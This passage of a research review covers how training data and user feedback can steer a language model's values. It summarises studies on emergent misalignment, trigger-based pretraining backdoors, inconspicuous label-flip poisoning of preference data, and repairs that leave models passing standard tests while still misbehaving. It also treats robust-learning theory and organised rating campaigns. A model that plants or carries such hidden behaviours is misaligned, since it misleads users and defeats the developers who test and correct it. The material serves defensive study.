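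A broad effect can still be uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across test questions, and that the model's internal activity before the harmful training helped predict where it would appear. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had exactly the same misalignment rate on the eight usual questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

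### Why the lesson might spread

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In the first, the training data is evidence about what kind of person would write it, so a model trained on reckless advice learns to write like a reckless person on every subject. In the second, training changes parameters that also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

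To test these, Nadaf had an untouched model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so the differences in the model's internal activity had to come from it. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects.

Nadaf then suppressed this pattern throughout a harmful training run. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while suppressing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This supports the first explanation, because the model seems to have had a general representation of a reckless speaker before the harmful training. However, all the results come from one modestly sized model, and suppressing the pattern also stopped the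 model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

If this explanation is right, an attacker may be able to change a model's values with a few examples that suggest a certain kind of person, without covering every situation. The model would fill in the rest from what it already associates with such people. Those associations come from the model's earlier training, so the attacker would have less control over the details.

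Most of these experiments trained models on complete written answers, which ordinary users usually cannot supply. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment, so rewards might have a similar effect. In *LLM Hypnosis*, rewarding insecure code changed a model's open answers more than rewarding invented facts did. However, nobody seems to have shown that ordinary users' ratings can cause such a broad change.

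### Examples that pass inspection

A programmer can at least see that insecure code is faulty. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, mostly used examples that a moderator would have no reason to remove. They trained GPT‑4.1 on 50 to 200 questions and answers about a single subject. One set contained free-market answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose, and another contained left-leaning answers to the same questions.

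Each model's answers moved in the expected political direction on subjects absent from its training, such as criminal justice and the environment. They also became more extreme. The original model never gave extreme answers to open questions about its opinions of various groups. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28% of the time, and one trained on 100 conversations about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan, gave them 51% of the time.

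Fifty examples of workplace advice that explained individual problems by social structures shifted a model about 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics set did. All these models scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the shift.

Language models did most of the scoring and may be politically biased, but the pattern also appeared when the trained models had to choose between two fixed answers. The effect was weaker in Gemma‑3‑12B, an open model, which moved about half as far to the left as GPT‑4.1 and a fifth as far to the right.

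The study also shows how hard it is to define a neutral reference point. Graham and colleagues wrote a third set of economics answers meant to be balanced, but the model trained on them still ended up to the right of the original. This could mean that the balanced answers leaned right, that the original model leaned left, or both. By contrast, a tester can check a model's answer about the notice period in one city by looking up the law.

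Preference labels can be just as hard to judge individually. When Fu and colleagues swapped labels, they favoured pairs whose answers were of similar overall quality, to make the change less conspicuous. Suppose a chatbot's users are evenly split between answers that favour the landlord and answers that favour the tenant. If a million users each rate ten such pairs at random, about 1,000 will choose the landlord's side every time. A developer could not identify a campaigner from such a record, which many sincere users would also have.

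Ordinary poisoning can also use examples that look correct. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters an example, such as an image, but leaves its label accurate. Careful analysis could usually reveal the alteration. But a fair-minded article about the benefits of free markets, used to steer a system's values, may contain nothing to find, because the problem is the overall selection of examples.

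### Undoing the change

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested which planted behaviours survive the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful and harmless chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models on good example answers, and after that with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

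Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made models produce gibberish, in some cases in response to every prompt, and it worked even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Another trigger made models repeat private instructions. The third attack taught models to prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or to favour a false comparison, and this bias appeared for anyone who asked, without a trigger.

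The attack that failed used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Later training included many examples of safe answers to such requests, which directly contradicted the planted behaviour, but it probably contained little about printers. If this explains why the attack failed, ordinary safety training should correct a shift towards praising violence more reliably than a shift towards favouring landlords.

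The evidence for this is mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which safety training failed to remove a backdoor planted through fine-tuning. Their own poisoned models often produced incoherent text when given the trigger for harmful requests, so the models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

With a single false fact, a developer can at least write correct answers and check whether the model now gives them. Repairs to broader changes have mostly been partial:

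- Graham and colleagues mixed equal amounts of ordinary assistant data into the training. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten political subjects. The right-leaning model still differed on two of the ten.
- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tried adjusting the internal activity of the misaligned Llama model towards honesty as it wrote. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.
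- Nadaf tried three ways of editing a model's parameters after harmful training, and the tendency survived all three.

A repair can also hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some common remedies in effect turned a general change into a backdoor, so that the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained certain cues. Developers can avoid this risk by restoring a version from before the change, if they know when it began.

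### Is it only a difference of degree?

A sceptic could object that these categories overlap too much to be useful. An attacker who teaches the renting chatbot that people from one country usually stop paying rent has planted a factual claim, but the chatbot may then treat the whole group worse by advising landlords to reject them. The preference for HP printers is also somewhere between a belief and a value.

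Backdoors can also change a system's values, as the attacks on helpfulness in *PoisonBench* did. In another test, Fu and colleagues poisoned examples labelled with the year 2024 or 2025 and left those labelled 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama‑3‑8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training. Once the first poisoned year arrives, such a backdoor affects every user whose conversation includes the current year.

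Poisoning a model to mention a name can also make its answers less helpful. Fu and colleagues poisoned Qwen‑1.5‑14B to mention Trump when a trigger was present. Its triggered answers beat the reference answers on helpfulness 26% of the time, compared with 58% for the unpoisoned model.

There is no sharp boundary between steering a system's values and ordinary data poisoning. An attacker chooses separately what to plant and when it appears, so a planted value can appear everywhere or only after a trigger. How far a change spreads is a matter of degree, but the degree can matter in practice. A developer can fix a wrong notice period by checking one answer, whereas there is no complete list of answers to check for a general preference for landlords. Subpopulation poisoning is already difficult to defend against for the same reason, and Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that no defence can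 always prevent it.

A broad change, if severe, is often easier to notice than a single planted error because it appears in more places. If 6% of a model's answers are clearly harmful, a tester who reads 50 independent answers has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but would almost certainly miss one wrong notice period. Users also noticed GPT‑4o's flattery within days.

Mild changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the renting chatbot used to side with the landlord in 50% of evenly balanced disputes and now does so in 55%. No individual answer is clearly wrong. A tester would need about 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and would also have to think of testing landlord disputes.

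The choice of questions can also hide larger changes. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers on the eight usual questions was 0.00, but they found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination with a wider set of tests.

### What to look for

Checking examples one at a time works better for finding planted errors than for finding changes in values. To look for a change in values before training, a developer can put a few of the examples into the original model's prompt and see how its answers to unrelated questions change. Graham and colleagues found that five examples usually indicated the direction of the later shift, though not its full size. The method takes little compute, but it failed to predict the broad effect of training on insecure code, so a reassuring result is weak evidence that the data is safe.

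After training, the most useful test compares the old and new versions of the system on subjects the new data did not cover. Some of the test questions should also resemble the training data, in case the change appears only in that context. A developer should report several behaviours separately, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. A control system trained on similar but unobjectionable data helps show whether the content of the answers caused the change.

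For ratings, totals are more informative than individual labels. If the chatbot receives 10,000 independent ratings a month on landlord disputes, normally split evenly, chance will rarely move the count for either side by more than 100. A rise to 52% for the landlord's side would stand out, because it means 200 extra ratings, even though each one looks normal. But the total would look the same whether a landlords' association had organised a campaign or a new rent law had changed people's minds.

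## What learning theory guarantees when some feedback is corrupted

A developer cannot check every answer for a shift in values, so it would help to know the most damage that hostile feedback can do. Learning theorists have proved limits on that damage for simplified learners. The limits cover every attack that uses up to a given amount of corruption, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only if their assumptions hold.

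### Regret and the corruption budget

The simplest learner from feedback is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of T rounds, it picks one of K options and receives a reward for that option only. A chatbot that chose among ten ready-made greetings and learned from thumbs-up (1) and thumbs-down (0) ratings would be a bandit with K = 10. Each greeting's true average rating is unknown, so the learner has to try unfamiliar greetings occasionally while mostly using the one that has done best.

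Theorists measure its failures by regret, the total reward it gives up by not always picking the best option:

regret = sum over all T rounds of (best average reward − average reward of the option picked)

If the best greeting pleases 70% of users and another pleases 60%, each use of the second greeting adds 0.1 to the learner's regret. A learner whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, never stops making this mistake. Good learners have regret that grows with √T or even log T, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

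Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an adversary who alters some rewards before the learner sees them, as in click fraud or fake reviews. The corruption budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in each round. Turning a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up uses one unit, so for thumbs ratings C is in effect the number of rounds the adversary can falsify.

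### Misleading an unprotected learner

A standard learner called UCB ("upper confidence bound") scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that option more. It then picks the option with the highest score. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make UCB pick a bad option almost every time with only a small amount of corruption to its feedback.

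The attacker sees every choice and reward but does not know the true average rewards. Whenever the learner picks an option other than the target, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the option's average below the target's by a chosen margin. The learner soon estimates that the other options are worse and rarely picks them again. Since the attacker changes rewards only in those rare rounds, the total change grows with log T. Raising the target's reward instead would require a change in almost every round.

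Suppose two options have average rewards that differ by 0.2, the rewards have a noise level of 0.5, and the attacker uses a margin of 1.5. According to the theorem, there is at least a 95% chance that the learner picks the target in all but 16 of a million rounds while the attacker changes the rewards by a total of no more than about 63. Over ten million rounds, that limit rises only to about 70. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, later reduced the growth of this total to √(log T), where T is the number of rounds, and proved the first lower bound on the total change such an attack needs.

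Ordinary users are much weaker than this attacker. They cannot alter other people's ratings, and they cannot lower a reward by more than the difference between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The result applies more directly to someone who has broken into the system that records feedback. It still shows a weakness in efficient learners, which settle on an option after few observations and then collect little evidence that could reverse that choice.

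### Learners that recover

One standard method tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. It is efficient with uncorrupted feedback, but an adversary who corrupts the first few rounds (a number that grows with log T, where T is the total number of rounds) can get the best option dropped.

If the developer knows C, the learner can allow for the corruption by using wider margins of error. Lykouris and colleagues also found a method that works when C is unknown. It runs several copies of the learner, called layers, and picks one at random in each round. A layer used once in every 1,000 rounds receives, on average, a thousandth of the corruption. If C is 1,000, that is about one unit, which does little harm. Layers used more often learn faster, but corrupted feedback misleads them more easily, so when a slower layer rejects an option, the faster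 ones must drop it too.

The drawback is that C multiplies the regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced this to an added cost with a method that never drops an option. It works in stages of increasing length and tries each option less often the worse it looked in the previous stage. A good option with a bad record therefore gets another chance, and old corruption gradually loses its effect. With high probability:

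regret ≤ O(KC) + Õ(sum of 1/Δ over the other options)

Here Δ is how far an option's average falls below the best one's. O means the formula leaves out constant factors, and Õ means it also leaves out logarithms. In the hardest cases, the method tolerates a C of up to about √(T/K) with essentially no loss. For ten greetings (K) and a million rounds (T), that limit is about 316.

The missing constants can be large. If two options' averages differ by 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure is allowed, a learner using the published algorithm's constants would still pick both equally often after a million rounds without corruption. A practical version would need smaller constants, and the proof might not cover it.

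No learner can avoid some loss in proportion to C. Suppose the adversary replaces the ratings in the first C rounds with coin tosses. The learner then has no information about which of two greetings is better, so in at least one of the two possible cases it will pick the worse one about half the time. It loses about C × Δ/2 before it receives any real information. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret grows only with log T on honest feedback, an adversary with a suitable budget can make its regret at least proportional to that budget.

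### Adding comparisons and context

In these bandits the best option is the same in every round, but a chatbot's best answer depends on the question. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that receives a question, picks two answers and is told which one a person prefers. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each preference depends on the difference between the answers' true rewards. An adversary sees both answers and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip at most C labels in total. This adversary is more realistic than the one in the simpler bandits, who has to act before knowing which option the learner will pick.

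A false label does most harm when the learner knows little about that kind of comparison, because the label then moves its estimates furthest. The method of Di and colleagues therefore gives each comparison the weight:

weight = min(1, α/uncertainty)

The developer sets α lower when they expect more corruption. The weight doesn't depend on who supplied the label, as a trust score would, so it also reduces the influence of honest people on unfamiliar questions, where the learner could learn the most from them.

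If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the question and answer, then with high probability:

regret ≤ Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ)

Regret here is the total shortfall of both answers. The number κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. When one answer is far better than the other, almost everyone prefers it, so the labels give little information about the exact difference. For the usual logistic curve, κ is about 0.105 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, but only 0.0025 if they lie between −3 and 3. Di and colleagues also prove that on some problems of this general kind, every learner must have regret of at least this order. For the logistic curve, they give a second method that removes κ from the √T term, but not from the corruption term.

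Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the √T term is 1,000. If the adversary flips 5,000 labels, or 0.5% of the total, the corruption term C adds 5,000, which raises the sum from 1,000 to 6,000 before multiplying by d/κ. The two terms are equal when C is √T, which is 0.1% of the labels over 1 million rounds but only 0.01% over 100 million. A smaller share of hostile labels can therefore dominate the bound in a larger service.

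Treating C as fixed means assuming that the adversary eventually stops. In the earlier example of a service with 30,000 ratings a week, someone who adds 50 false ratings every week reaches 2,600 in a year, about twice √T. If false ratings remain a constant share of the total, the bound on the average loss per round does not approach zero as the system keeps learning.

The developer must also choose α without knowing C. Di and colleagues set it using a guessed limit on C. The bound holds with the guess in place of C if the true C is below the guess, but if C is above it, regret may grow in proportion to T. In the example, guessing 1,000 leaves the bound about as good as with no adversary but gives no protection against 5,000 flips, while guessing 5,000 weakens the guarantee even if everyone is honest. They report that *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial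 Corruptions* (2022) proved this trade-off unavoidable against an adversary who sees the learner's choice. Once C reaches the order of √T, no method that is near-optimal on honest feedback can keep regret from growing in proportion to T.

For a language model, the bound may be too loose to be informative. If d were 4,000 and rewards lay between −1 and 1, the bound over a million rounds with no adversary would be about 38 million, while the largest possible regret is 4 million. The theory is therefore better evidence about how damage grows with C than about how much damage to expect in a particular chatbot.

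### Training on a stored dataset

Developers often train on comparisons they have already collected. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2024) assume that an attacker can inspect such a dataset and change a share ε of it in any way, including the recorded behaviour and the labels. They fit a reward model to the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the model explains best, and repeat this until the fit stops improving. When the data covers fewer situations, they also use other reward models that fit nearly as well, and pick a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

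The guarantee depends on what the comparisons cover. The table shows how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, depending on ε. It omits other factors, such as the number of features and the length of the task.

| What the comparisons must cover | Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in every feature | ε × exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| The variation relevant to the target policy, and its average behaviour | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
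| Only the variation relevant to the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

In the last row, halving the possible shortfall requires cutting corruption to one-sixteenth of its level. More data does not help if the same share of it is corrupt. The results also assume that the developer knows ε, and that both rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and say that testing the effects of corruption on large language models would be challenging.

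Random mistakes are much easier to correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, below one half. They replace the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO) with:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as recorded − ε × loss for the reverse label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 20% and the model gives the true preference a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for the true label and 1.61 for its reverse. The corrected loss is −0.24 when the recorded label is right and 2.07 when it is wrong. The recorded label is right 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss if every label were right.

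With n comparisons and d model parameters, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of:

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

With the corrected loss, more data overcomes the flipped labels, though a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as much data as clean labels would. The proof assumes that the logarithm of an answer's probability depends linearly on fixed features, apart from a normalising term, and that the starting model's answers cover those features well. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, the corrected loss did better than ordinary DPO when many labels were wrong. The correction would fail against someone who flips labels on only one subject. If 1% of all labels are false but 60% of those on that subject are, correcting for 1% has little effect there.

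### Results from 2026

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, address deliberate label flips in DPO. They score each comparison by how far reversing its label would shift the training gradient. The score is large when the two answers have very different features, and it doesn't depend on which label is recorded. If the developer expects at most C flips, the method removes the C comparisons with the highest scores, without trying to identify the false labels. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

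The resulting gradient differs from the gradient of DPO on clean data by at most:

distortion from removing data + Cδ/(N − C)

N is the number of comparisons and δ is the highest remaining score. This holds whichever labels are flipped. If training also stays within a bounded region and the remaining data is varied enough, the model's parameters can drift only a limited distance, however long training lasts. The main results require the same linear form as those of Chowdhury and colleagues.

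Yang and colleagues give a version of the guarantee that a developer can calculate from the scores alone. Its limit is never smaller than the corresponding worst-case limit for ordinary DPO with no defence, because both contain the C highest scores divided by N and the defended version adds further terms. The guarantee alone therefore does not show that the defence helps. Removing comparisons can still help if the discarded ones resemble the rest, and the experiments suggest that it helps most when the attacker has concentrated on high-scoring comparisons.

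Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, as they did with the simulated users who made up 2% of the total. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that instead tries to improve the worst share α of outcomes. Over T episodes with one comparison each, its regret is at most:

Õ((d/κ) × √(T/α) + dC/(κα))

Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 makes the clean term about 4.5 times as large and the corruption term 20 times as large. In these bounds, a learner that protects against rare bad outcomes is therefore more exposed to false labels. The result assumes that rewards are linear in the features and add up over an episode, and that the learner already knows how its actions change the situation.

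*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) defines the corruption budget as a limit on the total amount by which the preference probabilities of several sources may depart from the truth, instead of counting flipped labels. This definition is better suited to groups of raters who lean slightly in one direction.

### Capping each person's influence

Differential privacy, the noisy form of training mentioned earlier, puts an exact limit on how much any one person's data can change the outcome. Researchers devised it to protect personal information, but the limit holds whether or not the data is honest.

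In the strictest version, imagine training twice on data that differs only by the presence of one user. For any possible outcome:

probability with the user ≤ e^q × probability without the user

The same limit holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller privacy parameter q (ε in most texts) gives a tighter limit. If q is 0.1 and a new version trained without the user would have a 1% chance of favouring some false claim, the user can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

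For k users acting together, the factor becomes e^(kq). Ten people could raise the 1% chance to 2.7%, and thirty could raise it to 20%. With fifty, the limit is above 99%, so it offers practically no protection. These are upper limits, and a particular group might achieve much less. The developer could use a smaller q, but this usually requires more noise and makes the system learn less from everyone.

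The limit's effect also depends on what counts as one person. Many systems apply the limit to each training example, so someone who submits fifty ratings has as much influence as fifty people who submit one each. Applying it to each account fixes this unless the person opens more accounts.

Unlike the regret bounds, this guarantee does not require a true reward or an honest majority. But it applies equally to honest and hostile users, so thirty people reporting a real fault face the same limit as thirty trolls.

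### When most raters are biased

A learner can also do badly because it learns so well from biased feedback. In February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this as "objective decoupling". Each rater reports the true reward plus a personal bias and some random noise. Suppose the raters' average favours an action whose true reward is Δ below the best. Any learner with low regret as measured by the ratings will then have true regret of at least:

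TΔ − O(√(T ln T))

With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is roughly 100,000. Methods that score raters by how much they agree with one another do no better once most raters are biased.

The paper's remedy is to check raters occasionally against a trusted reference signal, such as a safety rule, and to reduce a rater's weight exponentially with each disagreement. If biased raters disagree with the reference more than truthful raters by some fixed margin, their combined weight shrinks towards zero, even if they start as a majority. In simulations with 80% biased raters, this method recovered good behaviour in a grid world, a hopping robot and a bandit.

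A cleverer adversary might lie only a little to keep its full weight. The main theorem limits such an adversary's bias to 2σ, where σ is the average size of the reference signal's error. This is because a truthful rater differs from the reference by σ on average, while a rater with bias b differs from it by at least b − σ. The biased rater can do no worse than the truthful one only if b − σ ≤ σ, or b ≤ 2σ.

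A steady bias of 2σ can do lasting harm, although Ghasemi and Crowley say that a bias this small is effectively not adversarial. Suppose σ is 0.1, answer A is truly worth 0.70 and answer B 0.65. If raters with 80% of the weight overrate B by 0.2, B's average rating is 0.81 and the learner prefers it. The learner then loses 0.05 in nearly every round, or about 50,000 over a million rounds. A small bias is harmless only if it doesn't reverse the ranking of the answers.

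The proof also assumes truthful raters make no errors, although the paper's model gives every rater some noise. If truthful raters' errors are as large as the reference's, the same argument allows a bias of up to 3σ. A constant bias might not reach that limit. But if the truthful raters' errors and the reference's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a rater with no random errors can have a constant bias of about 1.2σ and match the reference as well as truthful raters do, which is still enough to put B ahead in the example.

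An even more important assumption is that the reference signal equals the true reward on average. A developer who had such a signal for every kind of answer could average enough checks to find the best answer without any raters, although this might be slow or expensive. Elsewhere the paper describes the signal as only a set of simple constraints that are easy to verify. These can expose only raters who lie about what the constraints cover. In the grid world, the biased raters overpraised worthless candy and also played down the danger of lava, and the safety check caught them because of what they said about lava. Raters who lied only about candy could have passed a check that covered only lava.

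### What the bounds take for granted

The regret bounds and the theorem about biased raters compare the learner with a true reward that does not depend on the feedback. This comparison makes sense when the question is whether a program runs. For advice and opinions, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the true distribution of preferences is "an idealized and inaccessible object in practice", and that collecting more labels is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. If people disagree about what a good answer is, someone has to decide which labels are corrupted before the corruption budget C can be measured. A sincere rater who exaggerates to have more influence would count toward C just as a hostile one does.

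Most of the bounds also require honest feedback to outweigh false feedback by a wide margin, with either C far below T or a flip rate below one half. Ghasemi and Crowley don't need an honest majority, but they do need a reference signal they can trust. The removal method of Yang and colleagues needs neither, but it guarantees only that the model stays close to what DPO would have learned from unflipped labels. If those labels already reward flattery, the method doesn't correct it.

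A learner can also have low total regret and still fail completely on one topic. If 5,000 of a million comparisons concern that topic, an adversary with C = 5,000 can falsify every label on it. The learner may then give the adversary's answer every time, but this would add at most 5,000 times the difference in reward between the right answer and the adversary's, which is well within the bound.

Regret is least informative about value-level steering on questions that divide people evenly. If answers that favour landlords and answers that favour tenants have the same true reward, a system that moves from an even split to always favouring landlords incurs no regret. A group can therefore push the system to one side without violating a bound on regret.

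## When shaping a shared system is legitimate and when it is manipulation

Ratings alone do not show which feedback is corrupt, because a campaign to fix a mistake can look just like a campaign to plant one. Consider three invented cases, each with 500 accounts:

- A health assistant tells people with a chronic illness to exercise through their fatigue, which makes many of them worse. Five hundred patients agree to mark this advice down and explain why.
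- Five hundred fans of a singer agree to press thumbs-up whenever a chatbot recommends her music, whether or not it suits the request.
- A man who sells vitamin pills uses 500 accounts to reward answers that recommend them.

Most people would probably welcome the patients' campaign, shrug at the fans and object to the pill seller. Five tests might explain why.

| Test | Patients | Fans | Pill seller |
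|---|---|---|---|
| Do the ratings reflect what the raters think of the answers? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does each person have one voice? | Yes | Yes, with one account each | No |
| Is the campaign open? | Yes, if the group announces it | Yes, if they organise in public | No |
| Does the change improve the answers? | Yes, if medical evidence supports it | A matter of taste | No |
| What happens to other people? | Fellow patients benefit, but others may get worse advice | Some get unsuitable music | Some waste money or delay treatment |

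### Where each test fails

Honesty is hard to check because only the rater knows what they think. Some fans may sincerely believe that their singer suits every occasion. A patient who calls a misleading answer "dangerous" because milder complaints have had no effect would fail the test.

A developer can apply the rule of one person, one voice without judging the content. The rule would exclude the pill seller even if he used his accounts to correct the exercise advice, since he would still be claiming support he did not have. But the rule gives patients no more say about their illness than people who have never had it.

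Openness exposes campaigns that depend on concealment, but an open campaign can still do harm. The 4chan users who goaded Tay, for example, posted their instructions publicly. Secrecy can also be reasonable, since a patient may not want an employer to learn about their illness. It therefore seems fairer to expect a group to disclose its aims than its members' names.

The most direct test is to judge a campaign's content, but then the developer has to take a side when, for example, patients and doctors disagree about the evidence. A developer that accepts only the campaigns it already agrees with will also learn little from them.

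Health advice deserves more scrutiny than music because of the effect on other people. That effect can also count against a sincere group. The patients may be right about their own illness and still make the assistant too cautious about recommending exercise to people with depression, whom it often helps.

The best first test seems to be whether each person has only one voice, with closer scrutiny of the content as the possible harm to others grows. The pill seller would then have almost no influence, and the fans would have a little. The patients' complaints would lead to a medical review before changing anyone's advice.

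### The price of making honesty pay

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, severely limits how far developers can avoid judging people's motives by designing systems in which lying never helps. It covers any voting rule that picks a single winner, lets people rank the options in any order and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking, or one fixed person's favourite always wins.

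Suppose nine users choose a chatbot's default tone, and the tone with the most votes wins. Four want it blunt, three want it neutral, and two want it warm but prefer neutral to blunt. If everyone votes honestly, blunt wins with four votes. If the two who want warm vote for neutral instead, neutral wins five to four.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to preference labels. In its model, each of k people labels pairs of answers and cares to different degrees about known features of those answers. The developer wants to maximize their average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report.

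In one of their examples, Ruth cares only about brevity and Omar only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. With honest labels, A wins with an average satisfaction of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for B. Ruth then pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. A now appears worthless to her, so its average falls to 0.25 and B wins. Ruth's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Omar's falls to zero.

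Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such person can bring average satisfaction close to zero under an existing method. But any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, also has a poor worst case. With k people, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten people.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a version of the theorem. Either one person always decides, even if the other nine all want the opposite, or only two fixed answers can ever win, and both may be nearly worthless to everyone. This limit is for the worst case, and the loss could be small among people who mostly agree.

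The paper's remedy allows a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each person cares about each feature, then takes the median across people, with an allowance for uncertainty. If three people's weights on warmth are 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5 and the median is 3. If the third person reports 100 instead, the average rises to 35 but the median stays at 3.

The proof requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. This is often unrealistic because a fuller explanation is usually less brief. The method also needs many labels from each person, far more than chatbot users who rate two or three answers would supply. Part of the bound on lost satisfaction grows with k/√n, where k is the number of people and n is the number of labels per person. If the number of people doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep that part the same.

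A median can also fail to reflect the views of an honest minority. If 5% of raters care strongly about the advice on fatigue and the rest give it no weight, the median weight is zero. A median doesn't stop the pill seller either, because each of his accounts counts as a person.

### Altering data to counter a biased system

The case for honest feedback is weaker when the system does not serve its users' interests. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have little reason to remove biases that benefit them, such as a shop's preference for recommending its own products. They propose that users protect themselves by choosing what data to share.

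In their model, the company would choose some setting w if it knew the user's true data, while the user wants w + b. The company cannot check the data the user reports, but it knows the user has a motive to distort it and allows for this.

If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the user's report can influence the company only when the gap b is below 0.25. With a larger gap, everyone has the same reason to ask for more, so the company learns nothing from the request and ignores it.

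With b at 0.1, users can credibly convey only whether w is below or above 0.3. The company responds with the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user whose w is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is midway between the two responses, so they have no reason to prefer either. Users below that point do better by reporting "low" and those above it by reporting "high". With b at 0.02, users can credibly convey up to five messages. In this theory, the altered data is therefore vague rather than wildly false, and it becomes more precise as the two sides' interests converge.

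Aryal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including loan applications and school admissions, with two kinds of model. Averaged over different sizes of conflict, users gained in all eight combinations of dataset and model, though the gains varied widely. When the researchers added noise to the reports, users did worse on average in both tests with census data. The baseline was a company that ignored the user's report, so the results do not show that altered data works better than honest data.

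This is a reasonable argument that strategic feedback is not always wrong. But the equations depend only on the gap between the two sides, not on which side is biased, so they apply equally to a borrower who counters an unfair lender and to one who misleads a fair lender. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a campaign needs separate evidence that the system is biased. The equations also cover only one user and one company, whereas distorted ratings in a shared AI model can affect other people.

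### Asking the public

A developer can also ask a sample of people how the system should behave. The organiser chooses who takes part, so neither the singer's fans nor the pill seller can easily skew the results by sending in many responses.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for a chatbot. As *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes, they used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. The team turned the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. In their tests, the model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on language and mathematics.

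OpenAI used a survey to revise its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the model had already trained on data about human preferences. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

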